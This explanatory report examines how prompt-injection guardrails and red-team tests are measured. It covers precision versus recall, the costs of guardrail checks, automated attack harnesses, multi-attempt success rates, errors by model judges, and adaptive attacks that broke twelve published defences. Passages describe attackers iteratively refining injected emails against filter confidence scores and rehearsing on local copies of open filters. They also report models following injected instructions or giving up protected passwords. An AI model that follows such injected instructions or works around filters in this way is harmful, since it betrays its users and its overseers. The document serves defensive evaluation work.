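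Recall is the share of real attacks that a guardrail blocks, here 98%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly blocks, here 0.5%. Precision is the share of blocked inputs that really were attacks. Unlike the other two, it depends directly on how common attacks are. If π is the share of traffic that is hostile, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

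The numerator is the share of all traffic that is blocked attacks, and the denominator is that share plus the share that is harmless traffic blocked by mistake.

Suppose that a million prompts include 100 attacks, so that π is 0.0001. The guardrail blocks 98 of them. It also blocks 0.5% of the other 999,900 prompts, or about 5,000. Only 98 of roughly 5,100 blocks are therefore real attacks, a precision of about 2%. The same guardrail looks very different on other mixtures of traffic:

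| Attacks per million prompts | Attacks blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | about 5,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 4,950 | 66% |
| 500,000 | 490,000 | 2,500 | 99.5% |

The last row resembles a test set in which half the inputs are attacks. A vendor could accurately report its precision on such a set, and a customer with ordinary traffic could still find that nearly every block was a mistake.

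A guardrail with a precision of 2% can still be useful. It blocks only one harmless prompt in 200, and the user may rephrase. With about 51 mistaken blocks for every attack stopped, the guardrail does more good than harm if the average attack is more than 51 times as harmful as a mistaken block. That is easily true of an assistant that can make payments, but probably not of one that writes birthday poems. The calculation overstates the guardrail's benefit, because it assumes that every attack it stops would otherwise have succeeded. A well-trained model would have refused many of the 98 attacks anyway, and Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both the guardrail and the model's own training.

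Lakera has also published lower false positive rates. Its *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* gives 0.16%, with a score of 97.7% on the company's PINT test and a delay under 17 milliseconds. Its *The leading security platform to secure your AI future* gives a "production" rate of 0.01%. Both are consistent with Check Point's "below 0.5%", but a buyer should expect very different precision depending on which is right. With recall still at 98% and 100 attacks in a million prompts, precision would be about 6% at the 0.16% rate and about 50% at the 0.01% rate.

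False blocks are a bigger problem for agents because a guardrail may check an agent many times during one task. AWS notes that agents often take dozens of steps for a single request. If each of 30 checks has an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless step, about 14% of harmless tasks will be blocked at least once. At 0.01% per check, that share falls to about 0.3%.

### Moving the threshold

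Lakera offers four sensitivity levels, which set how confident a detector must be before it flags a text. L1, "lenient", should produce very few false positives, if any. L2 and L3 are progressively stricter. L4, "paranoid", is the default and should miss very few attacks, but it produces more false positives.

Suppose a stricter threshold raises recall from 98% to 99% and the false positive rate from 0.5% to 2%. In the same million prompts, the guardrail catches one more attack and blocks about 15,000 more harmless prompts. If a lenient threshold instead lowers recall to 80% and the false positive rate to 0.05%, the guardrail misses 20 attacks but blocks only about 500 harmless prompts, and precision rises to 14%. The best setting depends on what the assistant can do if an attack succeeds, which the deployer knows better than the vendor.

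According to Lakera, most customers begin by logging what the guardrail would have blocked, then start blocking at a lenient setting and tighten it later. Lakera's dashboard can compare how much of a customer's past traffic each setting would have flagged. This is a sensible way to start, but past traffic isn't labeled, so someone still has to read the flagged prompts to find out which were attacks. Reading them also won't reveal the attacks that the guardrail missed. The work continues after the deployer chooses a threshold. AWS, for example, periodically updates the models behind its guardrails without any action by the customer, and advises customers to keep testing.

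### Scoring security and usefulness together

Pfister and colleagues proposed a framework for making this choice, called D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model), at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference. It treats attackers and ordinary users as separate groups. It also counts whole sessions instead of single prompts, because an attacker can learn from one refusal and try again. With the measures the researchers recommend, a defence scores

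V = (1 − λ) × AFR + λ × SCR

The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attackers who never get through during a session. The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of ordinary sessions in which the defence blocks nothing. The deployer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, according to how much ordinary users' convenience matters. A defence that blocks everything has an AFR of 1 and an SCR of 0, so it scores 1 − λ.

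The attack data consists of 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players of a special version of Gandalf that ran in October and early November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks, in which the model acted as an open-ended chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot confined to one topic. An attack succeeded if the player entered the right password, so nobody had to judge whether it had worked. To represent ordinary users, they took 1,000 everyday prompts from a public dataset and wrote 60 awkward ones by hand.

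The false positive rate depended heavily on which harmless prompts were used. With all the defences combined around GPT-4o-mini, it was 2.2% on everyday prompts and 32% on awkward ones. The second figure comes from only 60 prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 46%, but even the lower end is more than nine times the everyday rate. A company whose staff often ask about passwords and encryption can't rely on a false positive rate that a vendor measured on everyday prompts.

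Defences also did damage that a count of blocks doesn't measure. Under the long system prompt, GPT-4's median reply to everyday prompts was about 15% shorter than without any defence. The researchers treat this as a sign of lower quality, though shorter answers aren't always worse.

Narrowing the task helped. Players beat an average of 1.73 levels against GPT-4 as an open-ended chatbot, but 1.28 when it only summarised. Combining defences also helped, because the word rule, the checker and the long system prompt often caught different attacks. Blocking whenever any of the three was triggered stopped 87% of attacks, but let through only 62% of the awkward harmless prompts. Blocking only when all three were triggered let through 99% of those prompts, but stopped only 15% of attacks. With λ at 0.5, these two policies score 0.75 and 0.57, and the best combination found scores 0.79.

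The third strategy was to end a session after repeated flags. With the combined defence, a limit of three flags stopped 75% of the attacks that had slipped past every individual defence. The limit can also cut off honest users. If the defence wrongly flags 32% of awkward prompts, and the mistakes are independent, only about a third of people who send ten such prompts will finish their session. Almost everyone who sends ten everyday prompts will finish, because the defence wrongly flags only 2.2% of those.

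The scores then depend on λ, which should probably often be high because attacks are rare. Suppose that one session in 10,000 is hostile, and that a successful attack does 1,000 times as much harm as a spoiled honest session. Weighting each group by its share of sessions times the harm per session gives λ = 0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Having no guardrail then scores 0.91. On the awkward prompts, blocking whenever any defence flags a prompt scores only 0.64, so the deployer would be better off without it. On the everyday prompts, where the combined defence blocked about 5% on average across the three models, the same policy scores about 0.94, which is better than having no guardrail. The results will differ for deployers that face different harms, and each deployer needs data on its own users to get a sound answer.

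D-SEC is a better guide than recall alone, but the evidence behind it is narrow. Players tried only to extract a password, the models are now old, and the scoring treats every successful attack as equally serious. The experiment used fairly simple defences and did not include Lakera's commercial guardrail, so it produced no D-SEC score to compare with the advertised 98%. Commercial products may hold up better or worse against attackers who adapt.

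### What a million checks cost

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* price list gives prices per text unit of up to 1,000 characters. A check for prompt attacks alone costs $0.08 per 1,000 units, and the full set of content filters, which includes that check, costs $0.15. Microsoft bills Prompt Shields the same way, and Turbo360's guide to Azure costs gives the rate as $0.38 per 1,000 records. Google Cloud charges $0.10 per million tokens after the first two million each month. Amazon also rents out GPT OSS Safeguard 20B, an OpenAI model built to classify content, at $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million written.

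The table gives the cost of checking a million inputs in one month. The assumptions are four characters per token and, for the language model, 500 tokens of instructions and a 100-token verdict per input.

| Check | Inputs of 1,000 characters | Inputs of 8,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Google Model Armor | $25 | $200 |
| GPT OSS Safeguard 20B | $73 | $195 |
| Amazon, prompt attacks only | $80 | $640 |
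| Amazon, all content filters | $150 | $1,200 |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | $380 | $3,040 |

The small language model costs less than Amazon's and Microsoft's filters at both input lengths. It costs nearly three times as much as Google's on the short inputs and slightly less on the long ones. If the model reasons at length and produces a 1,000-token verdict, the $73 would rise to about $253. Using a large general-purpose model such as GPT-5.6 Sol as the checker would cost about $7,400, even with the short verdict.

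Checking replies as well as inputs roughly doubles the bill if they are of similar length, and an agent that needs 30 checks per task multiplies it by 30. Prices also vary by location. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* for its separate European cloud lists the content filters at about €0.26 per 1,000 units. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced an 80% cut that brought the content filters down to their present $0.15. Lakera offers 10,000 free requests a month, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Lakera Guard*.

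For many deployers, a guardrail's mistakes will cost more than its checks. If an employee spends two minutes reviewing each of the 5,100 blocks in the earlier example, the work takes 170 hours. At $20 an hour, that costs $3,400, more than any price in the table.

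## How does an automated attack test work, and what does its score mean?

An automated attack test sends a system many prompt attacks, marks each response as a success or failure for the attacker, and reports the share that succeeded. This share, the attack success rate, depends on the system, but also on who wrote the attacks, how many attempts the attacker had and how accurately the tester marked the responses.

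### Generator, target, judge and report

Suppose Maria's publisher tests her assistant before giving it to the rest of the staff. The tester sets up a copy of the assistant with an invented mailbox and an empty calendar. A program called the generator writes an email with a hidden instruction and puts it in the mailbox. The assistant, which is the target, then gets an ordinary request for a summary. A judge, which here can be a few lines of code, decides whether the attack worked by checking whether a new event has appeared in the calendar. The tester repeats this with hundreds of emails, and the report ranks the successful attacks by severity so that the publisher knows what to repair first.

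Jailbreaks are harder to judge because testers cannot tell whether text is harmful by checking a record such as a calendar entry. They often use another language model as the judge instead. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how models' resistance changes over long conversations, describes a test that uses a panel of judges. In each round, an attacking model writes a prompt to achieve a particular objective, the target answers based on the whole conversation, and each judge separately scores the answer on a five-point scale of compliance. The software records the prompt, the answer, each judge's score and reasoning, and the largest gap between the judges' scores. It also flags any round in which the judge and the target are the same model. The attacking model never sees the scores, so it cannot adapt its prompts to the judges' scoring patterns.

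The final report may leave out most of this detail. The security vendor Reco tested an agent running on Anthropic's Fable model against five kinds of risk, including leaked secrets and wasted resources, and combined the results into a risk score of 0.044, which it rates as low. Reco reports 431 evaluations, which it describes as 10 agent snapshots times 99 scenarios times 3 places to plant an attack, but those numbers multiply to 2,970. Reco may have skipped combinations that made no sense, but the score is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which 431 it covers. The publisher's programmers would learn more from a record of each successful attack that they could replay after making a fix.

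### Where the attacks come from

The simplest generator is a fixed list of prompts, which is mainly how Nvidia's garak works. In a typical result from AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, garak sent 256 prompts of one type to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model hosted by Together AI. The model resisted 253, for a score of 98.8%. A fixed list is cheap to run, and because the prompts stay the same, a company can use it to check whether a change to its system made things worse. But the score applies only to attacks like those on the list, and developers can train their models on a public list. The sample is also small, so three failures in 256 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.4% to 3.4%.

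An attacking model can instead respond to what the target does. With Microsoft's PyRIT, a tester can give an attacking model an objective and connect it in a loop with a target and a judge. If the target refuses, the attacking model adjusts its attack and tries again. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that the attack success rate in Promptfoo's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacks ran over several turns.

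Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns, can also generate tests for a specific application. The tester describes what the application is for and which tools it can use, and a model writes attacks based on that description. For Maria's assistant, these might involve authors' contracts or unpublished manuscripts, which a general list probably wouldn't cover. These tests teach the publisher more about its own risks, but it can't sensibly compare its score with another company's, because the two applications faced different attacks.

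People still find attacks that software misses, so some testers run contests or pay bounties for successful attacks. Anthropic's earlier system cards (documents a developer publishes about a model's tests) included results from a live bounty in which participants attacked its latest model. In July 2026, Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Claude Opus 5. A tester can't repeat a contest identically on the next model, because the entrants change and learn. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests, saves the attacks so that they can be reused. For its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, it removed duplicate entries and selected 1,130 attacks that tended to work on several models, across 28 scenarios in which an agent writes code, operates a computer or uses other tools.

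The saved attacks are again a fixed list, and such lists become less useful over time. Anthropic stopped using Gray Swan's previous benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases, so the benchmark could barely distinguish one model from the next.

### What fifteen attempts buy

An attacker who can send Maria one email can usually send 15. In July 2026 Schneier highlighted a passage in the Opus 5 system card that gives results on Gray Swan's benchmark for both one attempt and 15. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, the attacker succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15. Sol could seem fairly safe or quite vulnerable to someone who read only one of these figures.

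If each attempt had the same 3.1% chance, regardless of the scenario and of earlier failures, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)^15 ≈ 0.38

The measured figure is only about half that, because failures cluster in some scenarios. An attacker who has failed ten times in a scenario where the model is robust will probably fail the next five times as well. In scenarios where the model is weak, the attacker succeeds early and the remaining attempts add nothing.

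Both of Sol's figures would result if attacks never worked in 78% of scenarios and each attempt had a 14% chance of working in the other 22%. A single attempt would then succeed about 3.1% of the time overall, and 15 attempts would succeed about 20% of the time. Other splits would fit too, but this one shows why nobody should extrapolate from one number of attempts to another. With 100 attempts, the attacker would still succeed in only 22% of scenarios. If each attempt instead had an independent 3.1% chance in every scenario, 100 attempts would succeed in 96% of them.

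In Anthropic's July browser test, the successful attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards were all clustered in 11 of the 129 scenarios. The success rate was 3.7% across all scenarios but more than 40% within those 11.

Older results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface.

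| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Expected if attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan, July 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser, July 2026 | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

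A deployer mostly needs to know whether its own application resembles one of the weak scenarios, and an average doesn't show that. If Maria's assistant is like one of the 11 in the browser test, the first malicious email may have a 40% chance of working, even though the model's published rate is 3.7%. This is probably the best reason to pay for a test of the actual application when the developer has already tested the model.

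Readers also have to check what a percentage is a share of. In a browser test from the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave its attacker 100 attempts in each environment but published the share of individual attempts that succeeded. The share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded may have been much higher.

Anthropic's models did much better than other developers' on Gray Swan's July benchmark. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, a lower rate than for a single attempt against Sol. The 15-attempt rate was 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, the smaller GPT-5.6 models, and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from any other developer. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have had some, so safeguards don't explain Anthropic's lead. The choice of attacks could matter more, because models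 that contestants attacked directly tend to do worse on the saved attacks. For this reason, Anthropic says the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable.

### The same model, two months later

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, puts Opus 5 at 4.8% within 15 attempts, up from 2.0% in July. By then the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Anthropic had begun to require outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. These classifiers look for dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests. The service can pass a blocked request to an older model, which for cybersecurity is Opus 4.8. The new figure therefore comes from a different test of a somewhat different system, and the totals alone don't show how much each change contributed.

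A repeat of July's programming test in the same document shows a far larger change. Shade, a Gray Swan attacker that improves with practice, made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Its success rate against Opus 5 with thinking (written reasoning before the answer) rose from 0.56% of attempts to 2.68%, probably in large part because Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests that got a valid response. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. This version succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5, with at least one success in every scenario.

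Anthropic calls this a stress test and points out that the attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers usually don't know the target in such detail, and making 200 attempts might get them noticed. Both objections are fair, but they also apply to the weaker attacker. A better-trained attacker raised the success rate about 34-fold with the same scenarios and number of attempts. A low rate from an automated test may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak, and readers can't tell this from the number of attempts.

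Fable 5.1 has the lowest attack success rate on Gray Swan's enlarged benchmark, at 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15. The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, has a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Fable 5.1's single-attempt figure is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.02% to 0.16%.

The stronger coding attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but every success came from a request that the older model, Opus 4.8, had answered. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though these may not have been typical, since the classifiers had already diverted the requests that looked most like hacking. The 56.87% figure is the relevant one for a deployer, who gets the whole system, including the older model. A researcher who wants to know whether the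 new model resists attacks better would look at the requests it answered itself.

These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. It describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports, but more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. By November, Fable 5.2 also had a card, with its own section on prompt injection. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that section and the rest of the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

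OpenAI also tests its own models, and its results rank them in the opposite order from Gray Swan's benchmark. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's August update reported that indirect injections succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was the most robust and Luna the least. The differences in OpenAI's figures are small and may not mean much. Gray Swan found large differences, but it used other attacks in other environments. Together, the results don't establish which model is safest in general.

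Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, have this problem. They use measurement theory from the social sciences to set out when two success rates can be meaningfully compared, and find that many comparisons are between unlike things or rest on poor measurements. The direction of the scale also varies. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection in a single test, which used known attacks on the model's connections to other services, and reported the result as a robustness score, where higher is better.

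### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a successful attack or count a failed one as a success. Let t be the true share of attacks that succeed, s the share of those successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

reported rate = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Suppose that 2% of attacks succeed, and that the judge catches 95% of successes but also counts 3% of failures as successes. The reported success rate is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03, or 4.8%, and about 61% of the attacks counted as successes actually failed. The distortion is worst when the true success rate is low, because there are more failures to miscount.

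| True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 12.2% |
| 50% | 49.0% |

With this judge, if a developer halved its model's true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would fall by less than a fifth, and a model that never failed would still score 3%. In principle, a tester can correct for this by rearranging the formula to get t = (reported rate − f) / (s − f), but the tester has to know f very precisely. If the reported rate is 4.8%, the corrected rate is 2% when f is 3%, about 3.1% when f is 2%, and about 0.9% when f is 4%.

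Allowing more attempts makes this problem worse. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a perfectly secure model has a 37% chance of at least one false "success" in 15 attempts and is almost certain to have one in 200. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) identifies this as a realistic threat to such tests, because an attack method that generates many candidates can accumulate false positives and look more effective than it is.

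Studies of language models as judges suggest that their error rates vary too much for a simple correction. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attackers could manipulate judges both when they scored single answers and when they chose between two. A judge's robustness depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. Two tests with the same attacks and the same target could therefore produce different rates because their judges used different prompts.

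Judges also make errors in both directions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work in which small changes of style caused judges to miss many more harmful answers, and other work in which models fooled classifiers with answers that only sounded harmful. *ADVERSA* raises the possibility that a safety-trained judge will score too cautiously and undercount successful jailbreaks, because its training to refuse conflicts with its task. A panel of judges helps reveal disagreement, but it won't reveal an error that all its members make.

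Prompt injection tests can avoid much of this. In Anthropic's browser test, a program inside each environment checks whether the injected action took place, just as the publisher's tester could check the calendar. The judging behind Gray Swan's result for Fable 5.1 must also have been accurate, whatever the method. A 3% false positive rate would have produced more than 200 reported successes in 7,124 runs, and Gray Swan reported five. Very low published success rates for jailbreaks deserve more suspicion, unless people checked the reported successes and a sample of the failures by hand.

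### Tests that developers arrange

Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself and brings in outside organisations for some. For prompt injection, Gray Swan supplies Shade and runs the benchmark, which it created with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic sets the conditions of access, including the rule that its blocking classifiers stay on, then chooses which results to include and publishes them in its own document. In September it stopped reporting benchmark results for older models that contestants had recently targeted, which made the comparison between the remaining models fairer and let it use more of the attacks.

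The terms of such work are seldom public, but METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published the terms for its part in the Opus 5.5 system card. Anthropic gave METR access to the model for ten business days under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. This shows that a developer can review and edit an independent tester's text before publication. It does not show how Anthropic deals with Gray Swan, because METR's work concerned whether the model speeds up AI research.

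Outside testers also make mistakes. Gray Swan found that runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used thinking, because the default setting of Anthropic's interface had changed. In the July computer-use test, Opus 5 appeared to do equally well either way, with attacks succeeding in 0.54% of attempts with thinking and 0.39% without. With the setting corrected, the September figures were 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without. Some of the change may come from the introduction of fallbacks to older models, but a deployer that had turned thinking off to save money because of the July figures would have had good reason to reconsider.

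The developer also writes the summary that most people read. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, criticises Anthropic for putting a reassuring headline above results that showed weaker protection against prompt injection. The analysis found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Both developers published the unfavourable results, so a buyer who read past the summary could find them.

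## How well do guardrails hold up against attackers who adapt?

Researchers often test guardrails on a static test set, a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker whose malicious email is blocked by a filter can reword it and send another. Filters that do well on static test sets have mostly done badly against such adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes each attempt to suit the defence. The main exceptions are the classifiers that some developers build around their own models, which cover only a few dangerous subjects.

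### Twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Most of these had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The paper came out in October 2025 and appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

The attacks all used a known method. The attacker tried several candidate attacks, scored the system's responses, then kept the most promising attacks and revised them. Software did this in most experiments, though people did it in a contest. The researchers chose the approach they thought most likely to work against each defence. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty automated judge is unlikely to explain the results.

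Defences that alter the prompt or retrain the model did very badly against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text in a prompt, held the success rate of fixed attacks to as little as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model retrained to resist injections, rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. MELON, which runs the agent a second time on a neutral request and looks for tool calls that recur, did somewhat better. Attackers who knew nothing about it succeeded 76% of the time, and those who knew its full design succeeded 95% of the time.

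### What the four filters added

The other defences included four filters, which are the closest to what vendors sell: Google Cloud's Model Armor, Meta's PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector, and PIGuard, from a 2025 research paper. The researchers tested them on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as office messages and travel bookings. The attacking software had up to 800 attempts at each scenario and received the filter's confidence score after each one.

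When the agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nasr and colleagues reported attack success rates above 90% against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. The table gives their detailed figures, rounded.

| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, Gemini | Median attempts to first success, Gemini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini |
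|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |

The figures for adaptive attacks are the shares of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, so they don't contradict a vendor's claim of 95% recall. In the median scenario where the attack beat Model Armor, 21 attempts failed before one succeeded.

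The first row is the baseline for the others. PromptGuard didn't change the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini and changed it little on Gemini. Model Armor cut it by 19 percentage points on GPT-5 Mini and by 10 on Gemini. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini seem to have succeeded more often with Protect AI's detector, but that comparison isn't exact because the researchers left some tasks out of its score when the filter had deleted the secret the attacker was after. PIGuard helped most, but Gemini with PIGuard was only slightly harder to attack than GPT-5 Mini with no filter, and it completed about half as many ordinary tasks as it did unfiltered. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small gains if someone tuned them to a tolerable false positive rate.

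They concede that filters are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, but their own results varied by product. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely and Protect AI's detector halved its success rate, while PromptGuard and Model Armor barely affected it. The test used a single, well-known attack template, and the last two products may catch others. Still, a deployer that wants a filter only for crude attacks has to check that it stops them.

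The researchers report that their attacks still got through when they combined guardrails. Their detailed results include one kind of combination, in which each filter was placed around the retrained MetaSecAlign model. Attacks succeeded in 96% of scenarios against MetaSecAlign alone, 95% with PromptGuard added, 94% with Protect AI, 82% with Model Armor and 64% with PIGuard. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the AI conference AAAI, reports that the success rate against a layered set of filters was 0% for a standard attack and 71% for one designed to defeat the layers.

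### People against software

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 participants, who tried to plant instructions in material that an agent would read. At least one participant succeeded on every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of those 29.

This is weaker evidence of human superiority than it sounds. The human figure pools everyone who tried a scenario, sometimes hundreds of people, whereas the software ran once on each. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the software beat the other two. A company that can't afford a public contest could therefore use an automated search to find much of what one skilled attacker would, but a crowd would probably find more.

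The contest is also poor evidence of how much a filter slows attackers down. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. This is probably because different people took part in the two challenges, or because participants had learned from earlier ones, since the filter could hardly have helped them.

### Were the attackers too strong?

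Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much work it took. The attacks on filters often needed little of that power. With Gemini as the model, half of the successes against even the toughest filter took 46 attempts or fewer. Someone who can email Maria once can probably email her 46 times, though a person might notice the repeated emails.

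A more serious objection is that the printing firm would never see the confidence score a filter gave its email, and might learn only that nobody had booked a call. However, only Model Armor is proprietary, so attackers can run copies of the other three filters on their own machines and read the scores there.

An attack rehearsed on a copy is more likely to work if the copy closely matches the target. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) replayed successful attacks against the same model and against others in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the original target but in only 12% on a different one. The 12% is an average, and success rates varied widely between pairs of models. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini beat GPT-5.4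 in 6 of 114. The tested models had no guardrail products, so the figures for filters could differ.

The researchers tested each defence separately, on the benchmarks its designers had used, so the scores can't be used to rank the 12. They also left out systems that plan an agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted text, because that design would have blocked their attack in most of the scenarios. Before opening the printer's message, such a system would already have settled on reading and summarising Maria's mail, so the message could not add a booking. Nasr and colleagues note that these systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. The finding that all 12 failed therefore applies to defences that try to recognise or resist hostile text, not to those that limit what the text can cause.

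The USENIX listing for Nasr and colleagues' paper includes researchers employed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, which all build protections that compete with independent vendors' filters. The 12 defenses tested did not include OpenAI's or Anthropic's classifiers. Five of the paper's 14 authors had also helped to write CaMeL, one of the planning systems that the study left out. However, Google staff helped to show that Google's own Model Armor fails, and the reason for leaving out CaMeL makes technical sense. These potential conflicts of interest are a reason to want an independent replication, but they don't invalidate attacks that the researchers checked by hand.

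### What an attacker learns from a refusal

Jain and colleagues measured the value of feedback more directly. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier answers, while the defender started afresh each round. A program checked whether each answer broke the rules of the task.

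In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% of the time against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, the rates reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively, and they were still rising when the test ended. (The abstract Jain and colleagues submitted to ICML gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.) A test that sends each attack only once would have found almost no weaknesses in any of the three models.

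Extra attempts alone raise a success rate, so the researchers also ran a version in which the attacker forgot everything between attempts. On three scenarios with the same limit of 15 attempts, the attacker with a memory won 13 of 36 contests, while the attacker without one won none. The sample is small, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance, so the attacker in those scenarios gained by learning from its failures.

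Memory also helps the defender. In another set of three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 57% of contests when the defending model started afresh each round, and in 31% when it could see the earlier attempts. A guardrail that scores each text separately lacks this advantage. The defender also loses it if the attacker can open a new session, and Maria probably starts a new session each time she asks for a summary.

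The overall rates also hide specific weaknesses. In a larger follow-up, Opus gave away a password it was supposed to protect in 30 of 60 contests, compared with 3 of 60 for Gemini. Attacks that relied on forged authority succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 contests and never against Opus. Adding one paragraph that told the models to trust the original task over later additions stopped the attacks in two forged-authority scenarios but had no effect on the password attack. Most of the other comparisons used only five contests per pair of models, and the scenarios involved no working tools, so the exact percentages matter less than the rise after the first round.

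### Classifiers that developers build

Anthropic protects some of its models with filters called Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what the model may discuss. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a subject.

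*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation of constitutional classifiers. A check that takes very little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which evaluates the question and answer together. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Paid attackers then spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious flaw, defined as a strategy that works on more than five of the questions.

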